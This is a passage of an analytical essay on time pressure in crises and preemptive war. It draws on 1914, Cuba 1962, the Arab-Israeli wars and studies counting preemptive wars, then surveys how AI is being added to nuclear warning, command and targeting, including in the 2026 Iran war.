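More information won't necessarily improve judgement when time is short. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI systems could worsen people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. Holsti studied whether the flow of messages overloaded leaders in 1914 but could not settle on a way to measure overload. The warning is plausible, but a system that cut a thousand reports down to five important ones would reduce the overload. Much would depend on whether it chose the right five,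 and on whether the leader had time to notice if it hadn't.

### Can a deadline help?

Twenty years after defining crises by their lack of time, Hermann did not assume that they always lead to bad decisions. *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* notes that a crisis can bring the best-qualified people to a problem, allow them to give it their full attention, and give them the authority to get around bureaucratic obstacles. But they get tired as the crisis continues, and if the time for checking information becomes extremely short, the stress may outweigh these advantages.

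Extra time can also cause problems. In his earlier essay, Hermann expected that groups inside and outside the government would commit to rival proposals if they had longer to discuss a problem, which would lead to hard bargaining. Governments can also use the time to prepare for war. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, Britain and France had about three months to consider alternatives, including a United Nations resolution. During those months, they coordinated the military operations that led to their attack on Egypt at the end of October.

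A longer crisis also gives each side more time to find weaknesses in its own forces. Hermann feared that leaders who discovered their missiles were more vulnerable than they had thought might see a first strike as their best chance.

Time to wait helps only if leaders want to use it. Holsti pointed out that no state in 1914 could destroy its enemies' ability to fight back with a single quick blow, but in the last week before the war leaders increasingly believed their enemies could and would do so. He concluded that leaders will delay only if they think waiting is better than acting and that the other side thinks so too.

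### Thirteen days in 1962

President Kennedy held his first meeting about the Soviet missiles in Cuba on Tuesday, 16 October 1962, and told the public about them the following Monday. In between, he and his advisers could argue in private because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not know that the Americans had found the missiles. A leader whose early-warning system had just reported an attack could not gain time through secrecy.

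On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers concentrated on air strikes. By the weekend, Kennedy had settled on a naval blockade, which put pressure on Khrushchev without killing Soviet soldiers. The air force had also told him that it could not guarantee that strikes would destroy every missile. The Americans did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. If Kennedy had been forced to decide on the first day, he might well have chosen a much more dangerous course.

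But the Soviets were using the same week to prepare the missiles. Hermann noted that American leaders saw the missiles' completion as a deadline, because attacking them after that might lead the Soviets to fire some in retaliation. The blockade began on 24 October, with American nuclear forces on high alert, and the danger of accidents grew.

On 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Under standard alert procedures, the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. The same day, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission. Kennedy's advisers mistook this for a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin, as Jervis would have predicted. They had agreed earlier in the week to attack an anti-aircraft site if it shot down an American plane, but Kennedy decided to wait. The next morning, Khrushchev announced he would withdraw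 the missiles from Cuba.

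## How often has fear of being attacked first started a war?

Schelling's players attack when they think an enemy attack is likely enough, even though they would rather have peace. Real governments that did this are hard to identify, because almost every government that starts a war claims to be defending itself. The two cases cited most often are July 1914, when the great powers of Europe raced to mobilise their armies, and June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt while Egyptian troops were massed near the Israeli border.

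### July 1914

An army in 1914 had to call up its reservists and carry them to the frontier by train before it could fight at full strength. Staff officers had worked out the timetables years ahead, and a country that started late would have fewer men in place when the fighting began. On 31 July Joseph Joffre, the head of the French army, warned his government that each day's delay would force France to abandon 15 to 20 kilometres of its territory at the outset.

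Germany depended on speed more than any other power. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, explains that Germany's generals thought they could beat France or Russia but would struggle against both at once. They therefore planned to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its army, then send their troops east. Each day that Russia mobilised before Germany did left them less time to defeat France. The plan also required German troops to attack the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of the order to mobilise, so for Germany mobilisation practically meant war, whereas the French and Russian armies could mobilise and then wait behind their borders. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914. Germany demanded that it stop, declared war on Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August.

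Van Evera argued in *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) that delay looked dangerous because Europeans believed attackers had the advantage when defenders really did. They had largely ignored the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, which had shown the power of new defensive weapons, and every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. In the same journal issue, Jack Snyder put much of the blame on generals, who preferred offensive plans for professional reasons and had few civilians checking their work. If Van Evera and Snyder are right, leaders badly overestimated the advantage of striking first, and a government that understood what machine guns and barbed wire would do could have let its enemy mobilise first and lost much less than it feared.

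Scott Sagan objected in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that the offensive plans had a sensible purpose, to protect allies. France needed Russia to attack Germany quickly, because otherwise Germany could send nearly its whole army against France. Germany had to keep Russia from crushing Austria-Hungary, its only reliable ally on the continent. An army that can only defend its own frontier can do little for an ally under attack. The two explanations are partly compatible, because alliances could explain why governments wanted to attack, and faith in the offensive could explain why they expected it to work. But if Sagan is right, a better understanding of machine guns would not have removed the pressure to move fast unless governments had also been willing to abandon their allies.

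Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that leaders knew mobilisation meant war, contrary to the popular idea that railway timetables dragged them into a war they had not seen coming. German diplomats had warned Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, that if Russia mobilised, Germany would too, and war would follow. Sazonov pressed the tsar for general mobilisation anyway, because he had decided that war was unavoidable. The tsar approved it on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day, which suggests that he too saw it as more than a routine precaution.

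Trachtenberg's argument is a good answer to the claim that leaders lost control, but a weaker objection to Schelling. A minister who thinks war is certain, and mobilises first so as not to be caught unready, is behaving much like a player above Schelling's threshold. The timetables cannot explain why Sazonov had become so certain of war, which is the harder question.

Germany also had a reason to want war sooner rather than later. Russia was industrialising and improving its railways, so its army would mobilise faster every year, while Austria-Hungary was in decline. The political scientist Jack Levy treats Germany's decision as preventive, and RAND lists 1914 as both a preventive and a preemptive war. But Richard Ned Lebow, whose work RAND summarises, pointed out that if German leaders had been following preventive logic, they should have attacked Russia much earlier.

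### June 1967

In mid-May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt, falsely, that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved his army into the Sinai desert, told United Nations peacekeepers to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

In May 1967 the Israelis could see the Egyptian divisions in Sinai but could not be sure what Nasser meant to do with them. Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, arrived in Washington on 25 May to find a cable from home warning of an imminent Egyptian attack, but American officials found no sign of one. The historian Michael Oren later described an Egyptian plan to attack on 27 May, which Nasser called off. But Menachem Begin, who sat in the Israeli cabinet that approved the war, said in 1982 that the troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack.

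Israel had reasons not to wait. Most of its soldiers were reservists, and the economy could not run for long without them. Its air force also had a plan to destroy Egypt's aircraft on the ground, which would work best if Israel struck first. The CIA estimated in late May that Israel would control the air over Sinai within 24 hours if it struck first, and in two or three days if Egypt did. By that estimate, Israel would still have won if it had waited, but the war would have taken longer and killed more Israelis.

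On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a single morning. Within six days Israel had taken Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

Israel's decision to attack in 1967 was less clear-cut than RAND suggests. RAND calls it the archetypal preemptive attack, and a relatively easy decision, because the threat seemed certain and the advantage of striking first was large. But the cabinet had split nine to nine over going to war only a week earlier, and Begin's remark suggests that at least one minister was not certain of the threat. The war does fit the theory in another way, because Egypt moved its army in response to a false report about Israel, and Israel attacked partly because of that move.

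Israel faced a similar choice in October 1973 but chose not to strike first. Hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, its intelligence service warned that war would begin that day, and the army's chief of staff asked to launch a first strike. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she feared that the United States would not help a country that looked like the aggressor. RAND cites this as a case in which political drawbacks outweighed a considerable military advantage. Israel took heavy losses in the first days but stopped the attack.

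### Three wars or twenty-three?

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars among the interstate wars since 1815. He counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker fought mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War.

Reiter thought preemption was rare partly because leaders know the danger and use diplomacy to escape it. He also stressed the political damage of striking first, which can lose a state the sympathy of allies and neutral countries. Meir's decision in 1973 fits this explanation well, but July 1914 fits it only partly. German leaders cared enough about appearances to want Russia to mobilise first, but they then invaded neutral Belgium, which helped bring Britain into the war.

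Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, arrived at a much higher figure by combining preemptive and preventive wars. He took 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997 from standard databases, whose coders had recorded who attacked first and which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to overturn the status quo. He then sorted the wars by attacker and target:

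- In 15 wars, a state content with the status quo attacked a revisionist one. Lindley counted these as preemptive or preventive, since the attacker presumably acted out of fear.
- In 53 wars, a revisionist state attacked a contented one. He did not count these.
- In the other 11, either both sides were revisionist or neither was, so the motive was unclear.

Counting only the clear cases gives 19 percent, and adding all the unclear ones gives 33 percent. To choose a figure in between, Lindley compared the attackers' strength. The contented attackers held an average of 45 percent of the two sides' combined power, while the revisionist attackers held 70 percent. The average for the unclear cases suggested that about eight of the 11 resembled the contented attackers. Adding those eight to the clear cases gives 23 wars, or 29 percent.

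This method fills a gap in the data, but it assumes that a weak attacker probably feared being attacked. The databases also don't record how soon an attacker expected to be attacked, so Lindley could not separate preemption from prevention. His rules produce some strange results, as he acknowledges. For example, the Vietnam War counts as preemptive or preventive because the databases list the United States as the attacker and North Vietnam as the revisionist.

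Reiter's three wars would be about 4 percent of Lindley's list. The two studies classify the same wars so differently that the 25-point gap between 4 and 29 percent can't be taken as the share of wars that were preventive.

| | Reiter | Lindley | Another view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1914** | Preemptive | Not counted: Austria-Hungary is both revisionist and attacker | Levy: preventive |
| **China in Korea, 1950** | Preemptive | Unclear: part of a war that North Korea began, with both Koreas revisionist | *Putin's Preventive War*: preventive |
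| **1967** | Preemptive | Counted if Israel is the attacker | RAND: preemptive |

*Putin's Preventive War* (2025), an article on the invasion of Ukraine, describes China's aim in Korea as keeping American forces away from its border, a longer-term worry than an imminent attack. Even the classification of the 1967 war depends on the database used. One database lists Israel as the attacker because it made the first attack in strength, while another lists Syria because it took the first military action of any kind. With the second database, none of Reiter's three wars is among Lindley's clear cases.

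Other writers use the word "preemptive" much more loosely. The historian Matthew Flynn applies it to Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a 2008 report for the Pentagon, describes the building of the first atomic bomb as a preemptive race against Nazi Germany. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that preemption is distinguished by how certain the wrong is rather than how soon it will come. That test may be reasonable for judging whether a war is just, but it groups leaders who have years to decide with leaders who have hours, so a count based on it would be of little use for studying the effects of haste.

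### Why prevention is more common

Levy argues that governments launching preemptive attacks usually do not want a war, while those launching preventive ones do. Prevention is more common, which is unsurprising because the balance of power is always shifting somewhere, while leaders seldom have good evidence that an attack is days away. Aggressors who want surprise try to hide that evidence. RAND lists eight wars between major powers since 1792 that a state started at least partly to avoid decline, including Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Germany's on the Soviet Union in 1941.

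RAND reduces the choice of whether to strike first to two questions: how certain is the enemy's attack, and how much better is it to strike than to be struck? A footnote adds that leaders will also want to know how much worse striking is than continued peace. The three can go into one formula. Let P be the value of peace, S the value of striking first, V the value of being struck, and p the chance that the enemy will attack. If we ignore the chance that both sides attack at once, striking first is better only when:

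**p > (P − S) / (P − V)**

The values below are invented.

| | Peace | Striking first | Being struck | Chance of enemy attack needed to justify striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick war, large advantage | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Costly war, small advantage | 100 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| Nuclear war, small advantage | 100 | −500 | −520 | 97% |
| Nuclear war, large advantage | 100 | −100 | −520 | 32% |

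When war would be a disaster for both sides, a small first-strike advantage justifies an attack only if the enemy is almost certain to attack. RAND explains American restraint during the Cuban missile crisis this way, arguing that a peaceful settlement was worth pursuing as long as there was some chance of one. But the last row shows that even when nuclear war is the danger, a leader might strike first on weak evidence if doing so would prevent most of the damage. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 followed similar reasoning, although it was preventive rather than preemptive. Israeli leaders were not certain that Iraq would ever attack them with a nuclear weapon, but they thought such an attack would be too destructive to risk.

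States that start wars have also become less likely to win them. In earlier work with Ryan Schildkraut, Lindley found that such states won 73 percent of the wars they started in the nineteenth century but only 33 percent after 1945. *Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow 2025) likewise finds that states that start wars are likely to lose them. Leaders who know this may see less advantage in striking first than a war planner would.

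### What does rarity prove?

Three preemptive wars in almost two centuries is a reassuring record only if there were many chances for such a war. If leaders had been in 300 crises in which they feared an attack and could gain by striking first, 1 percent of those crises would have ended in preemptive war. If there had been only ten, the share would be 30 percent. Reiter counted wars, not crises, so we can't tell from his study which figure is closer to the truth.

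Such crises may be rare because leaders avoid them. RAND notes that states tend not to pose an obvious threat to anyone who could remove it by striking first. If so, preemptive war is rare partly because of the fear that Schelling described, and its rarity is not evidence that the fear is groundless. Van Evera thinks that Reiter's count is too low, and that the few preemptive wars have been so devastating that their rarity is little comfort.

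First-strike advantages can also contribute to wars that are not preemptive, so a count of preemptive wars leaves out some of the harm these advantages do. As the discussion of bargaining showed, they leave less room for a settlement. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that a state that hopes to gain by moving first has a reason to hide its strength and its grievances, which leaves its opponent too confident. China moved its troops into Korea secretly in October 1950, and American commanders, who did not realise how many there were, kept advancing towards the Chinese border. Displaying the troops openly might have stopped the Americans, but China would have lost the advantage of surprise. Egypt hid its preparations in 1973 for much the same reason.

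There is even less evidence about nuclear weapons. No state has ever launched a preemptive nuclear attack, but there have been few crises in which one was a serious possibility. As with the false alarms, we can't tell how dangerous these crises were from the fact that none led to nuclear war. In many of them, at least one state also had forces that could survive an attack, so we can learn little from them about what leaders would do if both sides' weapons were vulnerable.

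We also can't assume that governments had ruled out preemption. American leaders considered preventive war against the Soviet Union in the first decade of the Cold War and rejected it. RAND found that opponents cited moral revulsion more often than the likely destruction, but they did not feel the same revulsion about preemption. NSC-68, the 1950 planning paper that shaped American strategy, called preventive war generally unacceptable to Americans but allowed for striking first if a Soviet attack was on its way.

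## Which parts of warning and command is AI speeding up?

A government that plans to strike first only if an enemy attack is on its way, as NSC-68 allowed, must be able to tell whether an attack is coming. Satellites and radars collect the evidence, analysts interpret it, commanders turn it into options, and a head of government decides. Armed forces are adding AI to nearly every step before the decision. Much of this AI is in decision-support systems, software that gathers and analyses information for commanders or recommends actions to them.

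Public statements often don't distinguish between systems that forces already use, have only tested, or would like to buy. Most of the newer AI for American nuclear forces is still at the planning stage. AI is much further along in conventional targeting, while analysts trying to predict political crises use it only on a small scale.

### Missile warning and nuclear command

Automation in this field is decades old. As Hays recounts, the United States began work in the early 1950s on the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air defence network, and missile warning is still semi-automatic today. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes software that applies fixed rules to satellite and radar data to recognise a launch and work out the missile's path. Human operators then check the result.

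Mishra and Reiner count this rule-based software as AI, though most of what people now call AI learns from examples. Fixed rules are an advantage in nuclear systems because the same input always produces the same output, which makes the software easier to verify.

| Step | What the software does or would do | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Applies fixed rules to sensor data | Deployed |
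| Combining sensors | Puts data from over 300 sensors into one picture | Deployed, by NORAD's account |
| Rejecting false tracks | Separates missiles from other objects | In development in 2024 |
| Alerting operators | Turns radar, satellite and intelligence data into alerts | Planned |
| Preparing options | Speeds up planning and checks on the state of forces | In development in 2024 |
| Sending orders | Picks the fastest secure route for a message | Planned |
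| Defending networks | Helps protect NC3 against cyberattack | Under way |
| Maintaining missiles | Brings scattered maintenance data together | Planned |
| Deciding to launch | Nothing | No known use or plan |

NORAD's sensor data used to sit in separate systems, so nobody could see all of it together. A system called Pathfinder combines the data, and Mishra and Reiner report that operators can now assess threats faster.

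Machine learning could also help operators dismiss false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also proposes using AI to compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, and to look for readings that suggest a faulty sensor. A similar check on NORAD's outgoing messages might have caught the failed circuit of June 1980 within seconds, though officers needed only two or three minutes to catch it.

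A more ambitious warning project is still at the bidding stage. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified reports into alerts, each with a confidence score. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Officers would still have to wait a minute or two for a satellite to detect a missile's exhaust.

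The alerts could go to an analyst who must approve each step ("in the loop"), to someone who supervises an automated process and can step in ("on the loop"), or straight to other machines. The request covers space and missile threats in general, not only nuclear attack. Senior officers also want AI in the command system for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026).

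General Anthony Cotton, who then led U.S. Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that the command was developing AI tools to support decisions. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that if a president asked how to carry out some task, Cotton wanted to offer options in a couple of minutes, when he might otherwise have to ask for a couple of hours. He seems to have had deliberate planning in mind, since a president facing an incoming attack would choose from prepared options.

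TWZ also reported that Major General Ty Neuman of the Air Force's Global Strike Command, speaking on a 2025 conference panel, suggested using AI for the next step, sending the order. An enemy may have compromised some of the routes a message could take, and a human operator can't quickly tell which are safe, so Neuman thought AI should choose the route. He was proposing this use, not describing an existing system.

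Officials have since confirmed the general direction. Major General Brandon Parker, U.S. Strategic Command's director of global operations, said that NC3 modernisation would include machine learning and AI to aid operators (U.S. Strategic Command, 2025). Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, listed AI among the things his forces are integrating (Salem, *STRATCOM*). Some plans are quite mundane. For example, the Air Force wants one AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems (TechRadar, *Why the US Air Force wants AI*).

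The Pentagon seems more interested in other uses of AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have followed the subject for several years, judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), their nuclear example of continuing progress is the use of AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

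### Targeting in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir built. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by using AI to find potential targets in hours of drone video. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) describes what the software now does:

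- It detects objects in video and satellite images.
- It combines these with other intelligence in a live picture of the battlefield.
- It keeps track of targets in one place.
- It searches intelligence reports, summarises them and drafts possible courses of action.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) adds that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, provided a further layer of reasoning inside Maven, and that Lattice, a system from the contractor Anduril, combined sensor data. All of these were deployed, but each one's contribution to any particular strike is harder to determine because the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples.

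The software seems most dependable at detecting objects. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had proved its worth and lifted a huge burden from analysts. But he said that automated analysis, meaning software that could take over the analyst's judgement, "doesn't exist today" (both remarks reported in Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). Maven can draft summaries and courses of action, but someone still has to judge whether the drafts are right.

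On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Agahi puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Breaking Defense gives at least 175 and says that out-of-date intelligence was reportedly to blame. Human planners made such mistakes long before they had AI. Software can process intelligence faster, but choosing the right target still depends on that intelligence being up to date.

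The Pentagon is also working on tools that suggest what to do about a target. In June 2026, one such tool was meant to give commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). It used AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Because a stated aim is not evidence that commanders are using the tool, this capability is best treated as planned.

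### How much time does it save?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the war, said that AI could turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". His remark, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), does not name the processes. A few other claims are specific enough to compare.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told the Senate that his staff had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence to an aircrew. During the war, AI "bots" did it in two to three seconds by converting the relevant parts to a lower classification and sending them to the cockpit. Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) reports that Conley said he had data indicating the tool had saved many aircraft. This very large time saving was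 in the well-defined task of getting warnings to crews, not in a commander's judgment of what a warning meant.

The Air Force also ran an experiment, DASH 2, on choosing the best available weapon for a target. Crews first did the job without software, and seven teams of developers then built tools to help them. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did alone. The tools were about as accurate as the human crews. Only 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, though a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

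Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem, so the number of options is a poor measure of how much faster anyone can decide.

An older figure measures staff rather than time. CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. However, the 20-person team was giving a demonstration, and other equipment had also improved since then.

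| Task | Without AI | With AI | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting intelligence to aircrews | 20–30 minutes | 2–3 seconds | A commander's testimony about the Iran war |
| Options for matching weapons to targets | 1 | 30 | An Air Force experiment |
| Running a corps's targeting | 2,000 people | 20 people | An Army demonstration |
| Giving a president options | A couple of hours | A couple of minutes | A general's hope |

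The figures in all four rows come from the armed forces that use or want the software. They may still be accurate, but officials asking for money have a reason to choose their best examples.

The most widely quoted numbers, the targets struck in Iran, are even harder to interpret. American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI was partly responsible. The Pentagon's total was 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. But O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says forces had reached 13,000 by the one-month mark, or about 430 a day.

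Either way, the first day was by far the busiest. Planners had probably chosen many of that day's targets before the war began, so we can learn little from the first-day total about how fast they could find new ones. The pace of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and munitions were available. To estimate what AI added, we would need to know how many targets the same forces could have struck without it.

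Figures for use are firmer, but they don't measure how quickly people made decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose by 89 percent from one month to the next during the war, and that peak daily use of generative AI, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), rose 4,425 percent. People were clearly using the software much more often, but this may have led to better decisions, quicker ones, or simply more documents.

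Faster targeting did not quickly end the war, which was still going on nearly nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted by O'Connor, thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory.

American air staffs still plan each day's sorties on a decades-old 72-hour cycle. CSET thinks AI could shorten the cycle without reducing quality, but found that the main obstacle is getting the data. Individual units keep much of it in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets that no other unit uses.

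### Warning of political crises

A satellite can detect a missile only after launch. Intelligence agencies also try to warn of wars, coups and attacks weeks or months ahead, when a government still has time for diplomacy. Warning this far ahead is the least automated of the three settings.

For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed the research and interviewed British and American officials, academics and companies. They found no AI system that could reliably predict where a crisis would break out or what would follow. Agencies used some AI tools for particular purposes, but not on a large scale. The field is changing quickly, so this may already be a little out of date, though a year and a half later Damchik was still describing automated analysis as something that doesn't exist.

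The American military used a system called Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, with apparent success, and the company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Rhombus Power's correct forecast of one war means little unless we know how many other wars its system predicted that never happened. As the earlier example of Bayes' rule showed, even an accurate system will raise mostly false alarms if the event it is meant to detect is rare enough.

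The rarity of wars and coups also makes these systems hard to build, because there is little reliable data to learn from, and in some regions nobody has collected any. Leaders' intentions are harder still to predict, because a decision to attack may be impulsive and even secret intelligence may not reveal it. Balakrishnan and colleagues see more promise in tracking many signs of rising risk at once and in working out possible outcomes immediately after a shock. They expect this to be most useful in countries that intelligence agencies usually neglect.

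### Outside the United States

Israel has used AI in targeting for years. Its systems, including Gospel and Lavender, combine intelligence and recommend targets. American tools are also spreading to partners. The Washington Institute says the United States reportedly used software similar to Maven to help Saudi Arabia choose targets in Yemen. Weaker states and armed groups may be able to use commercial AI instead. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that someone linked to Iran had tried to use Claude to help target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026). Anthropic's account is not evidence that an attack succeeded.

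Far less is publicly known about AI in other countries' nuclear forces. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, which shows that its armed forces want AI but not where they have put it. Russia says it has tested Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would have to steer itself across an ocean, but outsiders can't check how much its software decides.

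India's government said that Akashteer, an automated air defence system that combines data from many radars, helped stop Pakistani drones and missiles in May 2025. Pakistan's air force opened an AI centre in 2020. Both are conventional programmes. There is no good public evidence that either country uses AI in nuclear warning or command, but both are secretive, so we can't conclude much from this.

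### Who gives the launch order?

People sometimes claim that a nuclear-armed state has already handed the decision to launch to AI. No public evidence supports this. The closest known precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet Union's back-up system for retaliation. Its designers considered a fully automatic version in which computers would have launched the missiles by themselves. The version that entered service in 1985 kept people in the chain, and it needed three conditions before it would let them act:

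1. Senior leaders had switched it on, presumably during a crisis.
2. Sensors had detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. Communication with the military leadership had failed.

Duty officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to any surviving missiles. Perimeter therefore automated the checks before the decision and sent the orders after it, but left the decision to the officers. Because it responded to explosions and not to warnings, sunlight on clouds could not have set it off.

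Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few former Soviet officers and engineers. The duty officers apparently had instructions to launch if all three conditions held, and it isn't clear how much freedom they had to refuse. A Russian commander said in 2011 the system was still in service. There is no public evidence that it uses machine learning.

North Korea passed a law in 2022 that calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify how the order would be given, so officers acting on standing instructions could launch the strike without a machine making the decision.

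AI can affect nuclear decisions even when a person gives the order. The United States insists on a human decision, and China agreed to the same principle in 2024, but neither commitment rules out using AI to prepare the information that leaders receive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the areas of the nuclear enterprise that AI is already entering.

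Experts disagree about how far AI has entered NC3 itself. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes AI as already applied to some parts of NC3. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since some people count rule-based warning software as AI while others consider it ordinary automation. But Shanahan's claim about intentions is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's announcement, the same month, that modernised NC3 would include AI. His claim is more convincing if it refers only to the decision to launch.

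Other claims concern secret or little-noticed uses. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and official statements that AI is entering systems meant to predict a nuclear launch and help stop it. The claim is plausible, given how much the armed forces already use AI to find targets, but it remains an allegation about systems whose details are secret.

Shanahan himself thought it all but certain that AI would enter the systems around NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. He particularly worried that leaders might not know AI had shaped what they were told. Suppose that software labels a group of vehicles in a satellite image as missile launchers. An analyst includes them in a report, a second program summarises the report, and an officer tells the president that the enemy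 is preparing to fire. A person would still decide what to do, but the people in the room might not know that the warning began with a label that software assigned and that might be wrong.

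## Does faster warning give leaders more time or less?

Suppose software can label a group of vehicles as missile launchers in seconds, when an analyst would have needed ten minutes. The president's advisers could use the time saved to check the label or to act on it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds logical arguments both that AI will make nuclear crises more dangerous and that it won't. He thinks there isn't yet the evidence to choose between them, because armed forces have only begun to put AI into nuclear systems. The best evidence so far comes from conventional war and from experiments on other tasks.

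### The case for more time

AI could shorten the assessment of whether an attack is real, one of the steps that use up a leader's decision time. Horowitz argues that recognising a launch sooner could "buy back time" for the leader and allow slower, more careful thinking. Marion Messmer of Chatham House adds in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that leaders could use the extra time to de-escalate.

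A few more minutes for checking a warning could change a leader's decision. In the earlier example, a suspicious leader put the chance of attack at 33 percent after one reassuring check and 2 percent after four. If software let officers run four independent checks in the time they now need for one, even a suspicious leader would probably wait.

AI could also prevent mistakes. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make deadly errors, and that software might perform better. If so, trusting AI too little is also risky, because officers might believe a false alarm that good software would have exposed.

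Clearer information about the other side could calm unfounded fears. A government that can tell an exercise from preparations for war has less reason to answer one alert with another. AI might also help planners anticipate how an adversary would react. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation imagines a model that predicts how China would respond if American conventional weapons destroyed a naval base on Hainan island. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response and a 12 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam or Hawaii. Planners who had thought the attack was safe might reconsider. But they would have no good way to check whether the true chance of a nuclear strike was 12 percent or 40 percent, because no such war has happened. Peters wants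 people to make the decisions, with the model as only one input.

Horowitz objects that many gloomy predictions assume governments will behave foolishly. Armed forces want their systems to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates. These are good reasons to doubt that a nuclear state would hand its early warning entirely to software, but they do less to rule out a security dilemma, in which sensible precautions on each side can leave both worse off.

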